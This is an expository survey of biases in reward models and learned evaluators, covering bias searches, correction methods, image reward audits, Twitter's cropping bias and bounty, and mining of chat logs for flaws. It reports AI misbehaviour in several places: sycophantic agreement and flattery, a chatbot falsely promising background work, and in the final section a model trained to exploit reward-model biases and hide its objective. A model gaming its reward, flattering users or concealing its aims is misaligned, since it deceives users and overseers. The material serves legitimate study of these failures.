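Suppose a feature changes the reward by +1.2, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.7 in four pairs, so its bias strength is 0.5. If the judge prefers the plain version in three pairs and rates the fourth a tie, $J$ is 0.125. The feature meets the definition, but four pairs are far too few to rule out chance.

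Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, from Python debugging to conspiracy theories, and had language models turn them into questions. Six open models of various sizes answered the questions, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then looked for features that were more common in high-scoring answers. The researchers reversed the scores before showing them to that model, so high-scoring answers looked bad, which encouraged it to propose features that people might dislike.

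The search started with about 64 candidate features for each topic and ran for five rounds. In each round, the program tested the candidates on a small batch of questions, discarded some of those with the lowest bias strength and some of those the judge rated most favorably, and kept the features with the best combinations of high $R$ and low $J$. A language model then wrote four variations of each remaining feature for the next round. After the last round, the program tested the remaining features on new questions, using rewrites by three models from different companies so that one model's quirks were less likely to produce a false result.

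After a manual check, 17 candidates remained, from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of the 17 passed strict statistical tests for both the reward model and the judge on a final set of unseen questions. The 17 included ending coding answers with "Hope this helps!" and, in answers about consciousness, claiming to learn continuously from conversations. Another was adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or organisation to answers about events that never happened. In one pair, the chatbot couldn't verify a rumour about the video game Elden Ring in the original answer, but in the rewrite it cited a denial that the rewriter had made up and attributed to the game's developer.

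That candidate led Wang and colleagues to write and test a broader feature, adding plausible false details about a fictitious event. The false details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version containing them only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2.52-point lead means a 93% chance of being preferred, so the reward model favored false details far more strongly than extra spaces.

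### How the search reached triple spaces

The preference for triple spaces came from a chain of variations that began when one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typing error:

| Step | Feature | Bias strength | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
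| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

A search based only on the reward would have dropped this line after the first step. The program also selected for features that the judge disfavored, and the judge never preferred doubled words, which is probably why the program kept this line. The drop from 0.91 to 0.41 may not mean that triple spaces are less effective than extra spacing in general, because each step used a different batch of questions.

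Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 pairs for each. The reward model favoured them on most of the conversational topics that called for plain text. None of the original sampled answers contained triple spaces, so comparing only those answers could not have revealed the preference.

To see what the program might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for answers that open with words like "Sure". The first stage of the search was most likely to propose the planted feature when a good share of the sampled answers had it and a good share didn't. Later variations can reach rarer features, as they did with the spaces. In a comparison of three designs that each tested 320 features, five rounds of variation seemed to work better than testing everything at once, but the researchers ran each design only once.

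### When the judge has biases too

An obvious objection to this method is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is itself a learned evaluator. Wang and colleagues reply that they kept only candidates that people would find undesirable, and that readers can check the examples. This is a good answer for triple spaces, which hardly anyone would defend, but a weaker one for suggesting a mental health professional to a conspiracy believer who finds the topic distressing. In one example, that suggestion follows the curt refusal "I can't help with that", and some readers would consider the longer answer kinder.

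The reply also doesn't address biases that the search misses. A feature counts only if the judge rates it unfavourably, so a bias that the judge shares with the reward model cannot appear in the results. The LLM judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose flattering answers much more often than people did. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same preference, the search would discard flattery however much the reward model favoured it. Wang and colleagues note that their method can compare any two models, even when neither is better than the other. The method finds disagreements between models, and people still have to decide which model is wrong.

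### Known biases in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers, so they didn't need a judge. They tested five reward models, including the one Wang and colleagues had searched and an older one based on the DeBERTa model.

In the length test, each reward model chose between a correct and a wrong answer to school maths problems. The correct answer came in a version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. The older model did no better than chance with the short version but usually chose the padded one. Padding the correct answer made several newer models more likely to choose the wrong one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. The belief that longer answers score better is therefore out of date for some reward models.

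All five models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues began the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt, although the doubtful version is less misleading.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly without help, then added a suggestion from the user:

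| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The AllenAI model almost always agreed with the user when the user's suggestion was right, but it also agreed with 58% of wrong suggestions. Skywork-Qwen-8B was much better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but still abandoned a correct answer about a quarter of the time.

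Fein and colleagues also found two biases that researchers had not previously described in reward models. The models favoured certain positions in a list of options, and their scores varied slightly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The second bias is similar to that of the LLM judges that preferred résumé summaries in their own style. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models and found significant differences in the human values they favoured. These differences came from the language models on which the reward models were built.

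Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Before a reward model calculates a score, it represents the answer as a list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for long answers and for short ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. If $p$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$. The same method reduced the bias against doubt in all five models and the position bias in three. Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

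The method did not work for sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement made the models less likely to accept right suggestions as well as wrong ones. A reward model should favour agreement when the user is right, and subtracting a single direction can't determine when that is the case.

### Corrections that shift the problem

Even a correction that works on test answers can cause trouble in training. The model in training still gains from whatever else the reward model favours, so removing one bias may push it towards another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their training run with a length penalty is the clearest example. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and repeated each setting with four random seeds:

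| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. A developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have thought the penalty had worked.

Part of the explanation may be that expressing doubt makes an answer longer. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" has seven more words than "The answer is". At the highest penalty, seven extra tokens lower the score by 0.56 points. If the two versions would otherwise score the same, the Bradley-Terry formula then gives the direct one a 64% chance of being preferred. The reward model used in this run was also one of the five that already gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. But the rise in confidence was small,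 and sounding confident doesn't make an answer wrong. Something else must have contributed to the loss of accuracy, and the experiment doesn't identify it.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that an audit of fixed answers can't rule out such side effects. They describe four cases that have the same reward model, correction and audit results, and differ only in the language model at the start of training. In one case the correction succeeds, in another it succeeds but encourages a different bias, in a third the new bias appears with no improvement in quality, and in the last the correction goes too far and lowers quality. The result holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the audit, because the trained model will write answers that differ from those audited.

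They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model, or to choose among its answers, and then measuring features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they reviewed reported enough to show that a bias was gone and had not been replaced by another. In five of these works, quality fell in at least one setting. One was *One Bias After Another*, which shares three authors with the review. Its method lowered quality with one of five reward models.

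Another of the five shows how an average can mislead. Across all answers, the correction reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question in a set of general instructions, the four newer reward models tended to give higher scores to shorter answers after the correction. The second comparison matters more in practice because a developer choosing the best of several answers compares answers to the same question.

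Two methods from September 2026 deal with several biases at once. In one of them, *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each explanation by adding the supposed cause to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, 48% of the explanations from their best version passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. About half of the trained model's plausible explanations were therefore wrong or could not be confirmed, which is a reason for caution about users' explanations too.

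He and colleagues examined 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B and identified six habits that may raise the score without improving the answer. These include repeating details from the user's question and adding a precise confidence range, such as "roughly 80–90%". The second habit seems to conflict with the finding that reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, but a percentage can sound more expert than "I'm not entirely sure". The two findings also come from different reward models.

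He and colleagues then added these habits to losing answers and trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers lower. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so knowing the specific biases accounted for less than a third of the gain.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the final step of a reward model, which converts the model's representation of an answer into a score. The method uses the answers and scores in a new dataset to select which corrections to apply, and it needs no data on which answers people preferred. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which style conflicted with the voter's choice, average accuracy across five reward models rose from 33% to 51%, about what chance would give. Liu and colleagues also trained chatbots with a corrected reward and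 found less padding and sycophancy at similar quality. Lamparth and colleagues ask for this kind of check, although this one did not include confidence.

### Three audits of image reward models

Image reward models learn from people's choices between pictures, and those choices reflect both how well a picture fits the prompt and how attractive it is. In *Position*, first posted in December 2025, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the two conflict. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add features that people usually consider faults, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Image generators made a picture from each original caption and each altered one. Each evaluator then had to choose the picture that better fitted the altered caption. A large model that can read images supplied the correct choices, and its ratings agreed closely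 with those of human raters.

| Evaluator | Chose the correct picture |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences, did best of the five. In 2021, hobbyists asked a program steered by CLIP for a child's drawing and got a suitably rough picture. HPSv3 might have rejected that picture for its roughness. But PickScore, which was trained on preferences, did about as well as GPT-5, so such training doesn't always have so large an effect. HPSv3's developers used only pairs of pictures on which their raters agreed with more than 95% confidence. Guo and colleagues point out that this removes the disagreements that would reveal unusual tastes.

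In a narrower test, they edited happy faces to look sad, angry or afraid, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than the happy one only 19% of the time. It also scored both 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur and grain and clean AI-generated pictures of the same subjects. Although the prompt asked for the effects, the clean pictures scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have put them tenth of 12 on the leaderboard of image generators.

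*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, April 2026), an audit of demographic preferences, examined what happens when a program changes a picture to raise its score. The program leaves the image generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the random noise the generator starts from, much as VQGAN+CLIP adjusted its latent code. The researchers began with noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt mentioned only a doctor. They then raised the score without adding any demographic description to the prompt.

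When the researchers altered pictures to raise the HPS score, 89.2% of those that started with a non-White person ended with one their classifier labelled White. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures that started with a White person nearly always kept one. The classifier relied on CLIP and compared each picture with portraits of people who had stated their own race, so some labels may be wrong. When the researchers lowered the score instead, far more of the non-White people stayed non-White, so the classifier alone probably did not produce the pattern.

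Raising the score could also sexualise the person in the picture. Raising PickScore increased the share of pictures that a separate classifier flagged as not safe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

Abdel Magid and colleagues then compared scores for sets of faces to see whether the scores could explain these changes. The faces in each set differed mainly in race and gender, though details such as earrings sometimes differed too. HPS and ImageReward ranked White faces highest even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest", so the models were not simply linking White faces with good qualities. For prompts about occupations, male faces tended to score higher for jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and female faces for jobs held mostly by women.

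By contrast, an October 2026 audit, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, started with people. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of real people. Between the two photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so liking a picture may also have made the face seem more attractive.

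The tests of reward models don't have that problem. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes one at a time on 100 faces, including age, hair colour and a general "attractive" label from an existing dataset, producing 16,000 pictures. The strength of the "attractive" edit correlated with scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). No other attribute correlated more strongly with any of these four. The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, whose instructions to human raters put less emphasis on personal taste. An edit for attractiveness probably also makes a face look somewhat younger or more feminine, so these figures may include preferences about age and gender.

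The bias can override a direct request. Mannering and colleagues asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. For one generator, a separate model's average attractiveness rating of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bias could also affect leaderboards. In a simulation based on the participants' choices, attractive AI-generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead of less attractive real ones, which means winning about 67% of the time. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

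Subtracting an estimate of attractiveness from the score removed most of the link between the two. For HPSv3 scores of pictures from one generator, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. This corrects only one bias in the scores of existing pictures, so a generator trained on the corrected score could still move towards some other preference.

### What users found and what audits found

The audits tested open reward models. The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep theirs private, so users saw the effects of reward models that the auditors could not test.

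A search like that of Wang and colleagues might have missed the goblins even with access to OpenAI's reward. Suppose the word "goblin" added 0.05 points to an answer's score, while other small changes made during rewriting moved the score up or down by about one point. The average over 32 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.18 points, too large to detect the 0.05-point effect. A tester would need about 1,600 pairs for the effect to be two standard errors above zero.

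The table compares what audits found with what users found. "Users only" and "audits only" refer to documented cases, because users may have noticed more than anyone recorded.

| Found by | Feature | What the searchers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Length | Users saw wordy chatbots rise on leaderboards. Auditors could pad a correct answer and found that some newer models now penalise length. |
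| Both | Flattery | Users compared screenshots from many conversations. Auditors knew the right answer and could add a wrong suggestion. |
| Both | Polished pictures | Users could see the effect of quality words in a single picture. Auditors also asked for ugly pictures, which few users want. |
| Users only | Goblins | Users read many answers after training had magnified the habit. Auditors had no access to the reward. |
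| Users only | Pony Diffusion's six-tag string | Users typed the tags into the generator. The quirk came from its captions, so a test of the evaluator alone would not reveal it. |
| Users only | "Lucrarea" | Kaggle entrants had the exact evaluator and a prize to win. The audits looked at other models and at features that are easy to describe. |
| Audits only | Triple spaces | Auditors could score text that chatbots almost never write and users had no reason to try. |
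| Audits only | Invented details | Auditors knew that the events were fictitious. A user who doesn't know this sees a well-informed answer. |
| Audits only | Penalty for doubt | Auditors scored the same answer with and without doubt. Users see only the answer the chatbot gives. |
| Audits only | Higher scores for White or attractive faces | Auditors compared matched faces. Users see finished pictures without scores, and many may share the preference for attractive faces. |
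| Audits only | Values inherited from the original language model | Auditors compared ten reward models. Users rarely know which model a reward model started from. |

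## Turning user discoveries into organised tests (2020 to 2026)

Users and auditors find different faults, so developers have good reason to use both. Twitter did so after users complained in 2020 that its automatic image cropper preferred white faces. The cropper used a learned evaluator that scored each point in a picture by how likely people were to look there. Since 2018, Twitter had cropped picture previews around the highest-scoring point.

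### What users suspected and what Twitter measured

Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a screenshot of a Zoom call on Twitter because Zoom seemed unable to recognise the face of a Black colleague. Twitter's preview cut the colleague out and showed only Madland, who is white. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes the tests users then ran. Madland swapped the two halves of the picture and still got a preview of himself. Someone else put the US senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a long picture and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Another user wondered whether the model was responding to McConnell's red tie, but swapping the two men's ties made no difference. People also tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.

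The tie swap was close to a counterfactual pair, but two politicians can't show how a model treats people in general, so one user ran 92 trials with faces from an academic collection. Twitter said in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had tested the model before launch, with 200 trials for each pair of groups, and had found no racial or gender bias. That test was too small to be reassuring, because if the model chose white faces over Black ones 54% of the time, as Twitter later measured, 200 trials would give a statistically significant result only about one time in five.

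Three Twitter researchers then ran a much larger test. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, drew a celebrity photograph at random from each of two groups, joined the two side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. The company summarised the results in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), where equal treatment would mean 50%:

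| Comparison | How often the model chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White and Black women | 57% |
| White and Black men | 52% |

The margin of error was about one percentage point, but it accounts only for chance in which photographs were drawn from this collection. The collection had only 213 photographs of white women, so each appeared in about 47 comparisons, and another collection could give different figures.

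The preference also depended on what surrounded the face. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and compared the highest scores, the model favoured Black men over white men, and its preference for white women shrank. They suggest that the model favours contrast, since light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in most of the photographs. The user's 92 trials had a plain white background, and the model favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues call the contrast explanation speculative, but it fits both results. Users were right that the cropper treated groups differently, though it did not always favour white faces.

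With cropping, a small difference in score could also remove a face from the preview. If one face scores 0.81 and the other 0.80, the preview shows only the first, and everyone who shares the picture gets the same crop.

### A complaint about particular photographs

Users also complained that some previews showed women's chests instead of their heads. Yee and colleagues checked 100 tall photographs of each gender and found that the model cropped away from the head in no more than three of each group. In those, it had usually picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. Twitter concluded that there was no evidence of bias towards women's bodies.

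In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane started from the pictures users had complained about, which were full-length red-carpet photographs taken in front of walls of logos. They collected 336 similar photographs of women. Twitter's model cropped 138 of them (41%) to focus on the body, while Google's and Apple's croppers almost always kept the face.

The two studies largely agree about the cause. The model picked out logos, text and accessories, which on the red carpet were often level with the woman's body. But anyone who relied on Twitter's sample would have underestimated the risk for these photographs more than tenfold. Prabhu and colleagues included no men, so their figures don't show whether a man in front of the same wall would have fared any better. A test of a user's complaint needs examples like the user's own as well as a random sample.

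### The bias bounty of 2021

In May 2021 Twitter stopped cropping ordinary photographs in its phone apps because it had decided that people should choose how to crop them. It then invited outsiders to look for other biases in the cropping model. Twitter's announcement, *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), offered them the model and the cropping code, and set a submission period of 30 July to 6 August. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Twitter had eight entries a few hours before the deadline and four times as many by the next morning.

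Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won first prize. He altered computer-generated faces to raise the model's score, while keeping the rest of each face relatively unchanged. The higher-scoring faces had lighter or warmer, smoother skin, and often looked younger, slimmer and more feminine. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* gives his figures for three of the changes that raised the score: lighter skin in 37% of cases, a more stereotypically feminine look in a quarter and a younger look in 18%.

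Several features often changed together, so the altered faces show what kinds of changes raise the score but not how much each feature contributes. The coder also judged how feminine a face looked by impression. Still, the method could reveal preferences that nobody had thought to test for. Twitter's large test had compared only four groups, defined by race and gender, so it could not have found a preference for slim faces.

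The runner-up, Halt AI, found that the model almost never chose people with white hair in group photographs, according to Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*. Roya Pakzad showed that it favoured English text over Arabic in memes. The software engineer Vincenzo di Cicco found that it preferred emoji with lighter skin (The Next Web, 2021).

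The model had learned from recordings of where people looked in pictures, and Tech Brew notes that the people in such studies are often students. Some of these preferences may therefore accurately reproduce what one group of viewers looked at first. The fault may lie in the choice of what the model was trained to imitate, as with chatbots that flatter because users like flattery.

By the time of the bounty, Twitter had largely stopped using the model, and a spokesperson told ZDNet that the aim was not to find further changes to make to the product. The contest is good evidence that outsiders with access to a model can find many biases in a week, but we can't learn much from it about how a company would respond to faults in an evaluator it still needed.

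### How users investigate together

Shen and colleagues call this kind of investigation everyday algorithm auditing, in which people notice and question harmful behaviour in systems they already use. They collected 15 cases and studied four closely. Typically, someone runs into a problem and tells others, who suggest explanations and test them. Ideally the company then fixes the problem, though many investigations end before that.

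Users can find problems that developers miss because they use the system in situations the developers didn't anticipate. Shen and colleagues describe developers who spent months removing racial and gender biases from an image-captioning system, then learned after its release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

The attention a claim gets is a poor guide to whether it is true. Small-business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences in Yelp's own forums, and their complaints led to many lawsuits, but nobody proved the claim. Hotel guests who gave the lowest mark in every category on Booking.com found that the site turned these into an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could verify this with one review, yet it received little publicity. Guests had no forum on Booking.com where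 they could compare experiences, and they had less at stake than the business owners. The site eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

Even two complaints about the same evaluator can draw very different amounts of attention. In January 2019, a user pointed out that Twitter had cropped the heads off two women in a news picture but not those of the two men beside them. Hardly anyone joined in, whereas thousands took part in the argument about race the following year. Shen and colleagues consider several reasons for the difference, including the prominence of Black Lives Matter in 2020, but leave the question open.

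Later researchers have tried to give such investigations more structure. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system that lets users examine generative AI together and report harms in a form developers can act on. The project began with a study of the needs of 11 users and seven industry practitioners who had worked with users on audits. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing methods miss harms that depend on how a particular person uses a personalised system. A researcher who sends a standard set of prompts to a chatbot won't see how it responds to someone whose earlier conversations are stored in its memory. For example, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made its flattery in April 2025 worse.

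### Searching conversations for signs of trouble

A community can test a problem only after somebody reports it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for problems in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, including problems the user never noticed. Reasoning models acting as judges read past conversations from users whose settings allow it and pick out those in which the user's mood gets worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and group their diagnoses into themes.

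Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT didn't check what the user meant before writing one that deleted entire rows. In another, ChatGPT said it would work in the background, kept the user waiting for hours and then said it couldn't do the work. A third user grew annoyed because eight replies in a row ended with the same offer of further help, though any one of them would have seemed harmless alone, as with the goblins.

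"Twice as likely" can still leave a lot of searching to do, and OpenAI has not published the underlying rates. Suppose the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. Then 98% of the selected conversations contain no violation. About 82% of all violations are in conversations that the search never selects:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.02} \approx 0.82$$

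Flattery is especially likely to be among them, because users tend to like it, as Cheng and colleagues found. Some conversations are also selected by luck. One was selected because the user seemed distressed, but the distress was in a message the user wanted ChatGPT to rewrite, a plea for a gift card that may have been part of a scam.

Sheahan compared three OpenAI models as judges, on a test set that mixed real conversations with ones that human testers had written to provoke bad behaviour. Each judge rated the severity of any problem from 0 to 7, and Sheahan compared the ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, both on severity and on the F1 score, which combines two measures of detection:

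$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the problems a judge flags that are real, and recall is the share of real problems it flags. Giving a judge longer to reason helped, but less than using a stronger model.

The test set was built to contain a higher share of problems than real use, which makes precision look better. Suppose a judge catches 80% of problems and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless conversations. Its alarms are correct 94% of the time if half the conversations contain a problem, but only 14% of the time if 1% of them do.

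As a check, OpenAI had the judges compare three versions of ChatGPT without telling them what to expect. They found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o but also less likely to say untrue things, which matched public opinion and OpenAI's own tests. The judges can therefore detect large, familiar differences, but their diagnoses of unfamiliar problems need separate confirmation because the judges are learned evaluators too. Conversations alone also can't reveal which reward caused a habit, as in the goblin case.

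Sheahan stresses that OpenAI does not train its models to improve the user's mood. If it did, the method could recreate the problem of April 2025.

### From a rumour to a test

Suppose students at a college believe that ending an essay with a compliment raises the grade an LLM judge gives the essay. The college could test this belief, and almost any other phrase thought to raise grades, in a similar way.

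The college first collects students' reports, including the exact wording, essay, mark, date and grader version. It asks for failures as well as successes. It then merges duplicates. If 45 of 60 posts repeat one student's advice, the college has at most 16 independent reports. That number can help it decide what to test first, but it isn't evidence that the advice works. Suppose 20 different claims remain after merging.

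Each claim has to name one feature. "Being nice to the marker helps" could mean several things, while "adding a final sentence that praises the question raises the mark" is specific enough to test. The claim shouldn't cover instructions to the grader, such as "Please give this essay full marks". The college also specifies which essays the claim covers, since a preference may appear in one subject but not another.

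Next come the counterfactual pairs. An added compliment also makes an essay longer and gives it a clearer ending, so comparing it with the original would mix three changes. The college instead adds one of two sentences of equal length:

- "Thank you for setting such a thought-provoking question."
- "That concludes my answer to the question above."

It makes both versions of 200 essays, from weak to excellent, and has the judge mark each version several times, because an LLM judge may give the same text different marks. If $d_i$ is the compliment's advantage in essay $i$ and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences, the average effect and its standard error are

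$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the compliment adds 1.5 marks out of 100 on average, and $s$ is 6. The standard error is 0.42, so the effect is about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

The college must then allow for the other 19 claims, because useless ones can pass by chance, as with image keywords. A simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 20, so an effect has to be about three standard errors from zero. The compliment still passes, but an average gain of one mark would fail, even though it would have passed if it were the only claim tested. The college has to count every claim it tested, including those it lost interest in.

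To find out whether people share the preference, the college asks teachers to mark the essays without telling them what it is testing. Each teacher sees only one version of an essay. Suppose the compliment raises the teachers' marks by 0.2 on average, with a standard error of 0.5. The gap between the judge and the teachers is then 1.3 marks, only about two standard errors, so the college should collect more marks before concluding that compliments don't affect teachers. If compliments raised the teachers' marks as much as the judge's, the judge might have learned the preference from people. It would still be a bias if the marking guide rewards only argument and evidence.

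To correct this bias, the college could delete closing compliments before the judge reads the essay, tell the judge to ignore them, or train it on pairs of essays with and without the compliment, both given the same mark. It could also stop using the judge for this task, as Twitter did with its image cropper.

The college should retest with new essays, because the first result may have been partly luck. It should also vary the wording and position of the compliments, in case the repair works only on the sentence it tested. An instruction to ignore flattery might also make the judge mark down polite essays, so the college should check for side effects, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend for reward models. The judge's marks for ordinary essays should still agree with the teachers' marks. If the college changes models, it has to test again.

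### Who takes part and who benefits

People who report faults are not a representative sample of users. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) cites earlier findings that people's own experience of bias strongly influences how they investigate. This matters little when testing a reported fault, because the result doesn't depend on how many people believe the claim. But testing can't help with faults that nobody has reported, and a bounty's rules can leave more of them unreported. In its bounty, Twitter gave extra points for biases that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged work on harms to small groups such as trans people, who may suffer some of the worst harms. Twitter's team disagreed with some of the judges' results and added honourable mentions for important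 findings that had scored too low to win.

People who profit from a trick have a reason to keep it secret, as some sellers of AI images and some Kaggle teams did. A bounty has to compete with the value of the secret, and Twitter's top prize was $3,500. The Kaggle winners explained "lucrarea" after the contest, which suggests that organisers could set a deadline and pay for explanations. Twitter's rules partly did this by giving more points to entrants who explained clearly how a bias would harm people.

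Much of the work is also unpaid. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team behind the bounty, told Tech Brew that companies were "essentially getting free labor" from users who investigated their systems. The bounty only partly changed that, since its five prizes totalled $7,000, or about $220 for each of roughly 32 entries, and most entrants received nothing. Paying for each confirmed fault would be fairer but would encourage people to split one fault into several reports. Costanza-Chock welcomed the bounty but said that companies also need internal teams, outside auditors and regulation. *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (Smith, 2022) summarises a report by the League that calls for public disclosure of findings and more protection for outside researchers.

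### When people and models read about the tricks

Publishing a fault shows people how to exploit it. When Twitter gave Kulynych the prize, it pointed out that his results implied someone could use a beauty filter to get into the preview. Another entry showed that adding padding around a picture could stop the cropper from cutting anything off, which many users would have found useful. Developers can limit the damage by asking for time to repair a fault before it is published. Keeping it secret indefinitely is harder to justify, because outsiders then can't check the repair. Twitter acknowledged in 2020 that it should have published its original test so that others could reproduce it.

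In a 2025 Anthropic study, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit reward-model biases and hide that it was doing so, then challenged four teams to discover its objective. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases, such as preferences for chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations. They then had it write several answers to each of many prompts and scored each answer by how many biases it exploited. Next, they trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answers to the lowest-scoring ones. For this stage they held out five biases, removing any example in which one of them could apply.

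The model still began to exploit those five biases more often, even though it had been given only descriptions of them and no reward for exploiting them. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this with 100 prompts for each bias and an LLM judge that decided whether each answer exploited it. When they trained the model just to imitate high-scoring answers, without showing it low-scoring ones, the behaviour carried over less to the held-out biases.

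They also trained the model to conceal its objective. Before this training, the model often mentioned the biases under automated questioning, but afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew what it was hiding. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared both when it exploited a bias and when it read the documents. The pattern also appeared in text about chemistry and other technical subjects, so it is only weak evidence that the model had linked its behaviour to what it had read.

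The researchers used a concentrated collection of documents and then rewarded the model for exploiting 46 of the biases. A real training set contains such material among vast amounts of other text, so these results don't mean that a few forum posts will corrupt a chatbot. The danger is greatest when a developer's reward model has some of the biases described in the chatbot's training data. Training would then reward the chatbot for exploiting those biases, and it might also try to exploit others from the same descriptions.

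Developers could filter detailed lists of biases out of their training data, and researchers could make this easier by publishing test pairs as clearly marked files instead of web text. Filtering is less practical for magic words that thousands of people have repeated in guides and forums. Fixing the reward model would help more, because a chatbot that had read about a bias would then get no extra reward for acting on it.
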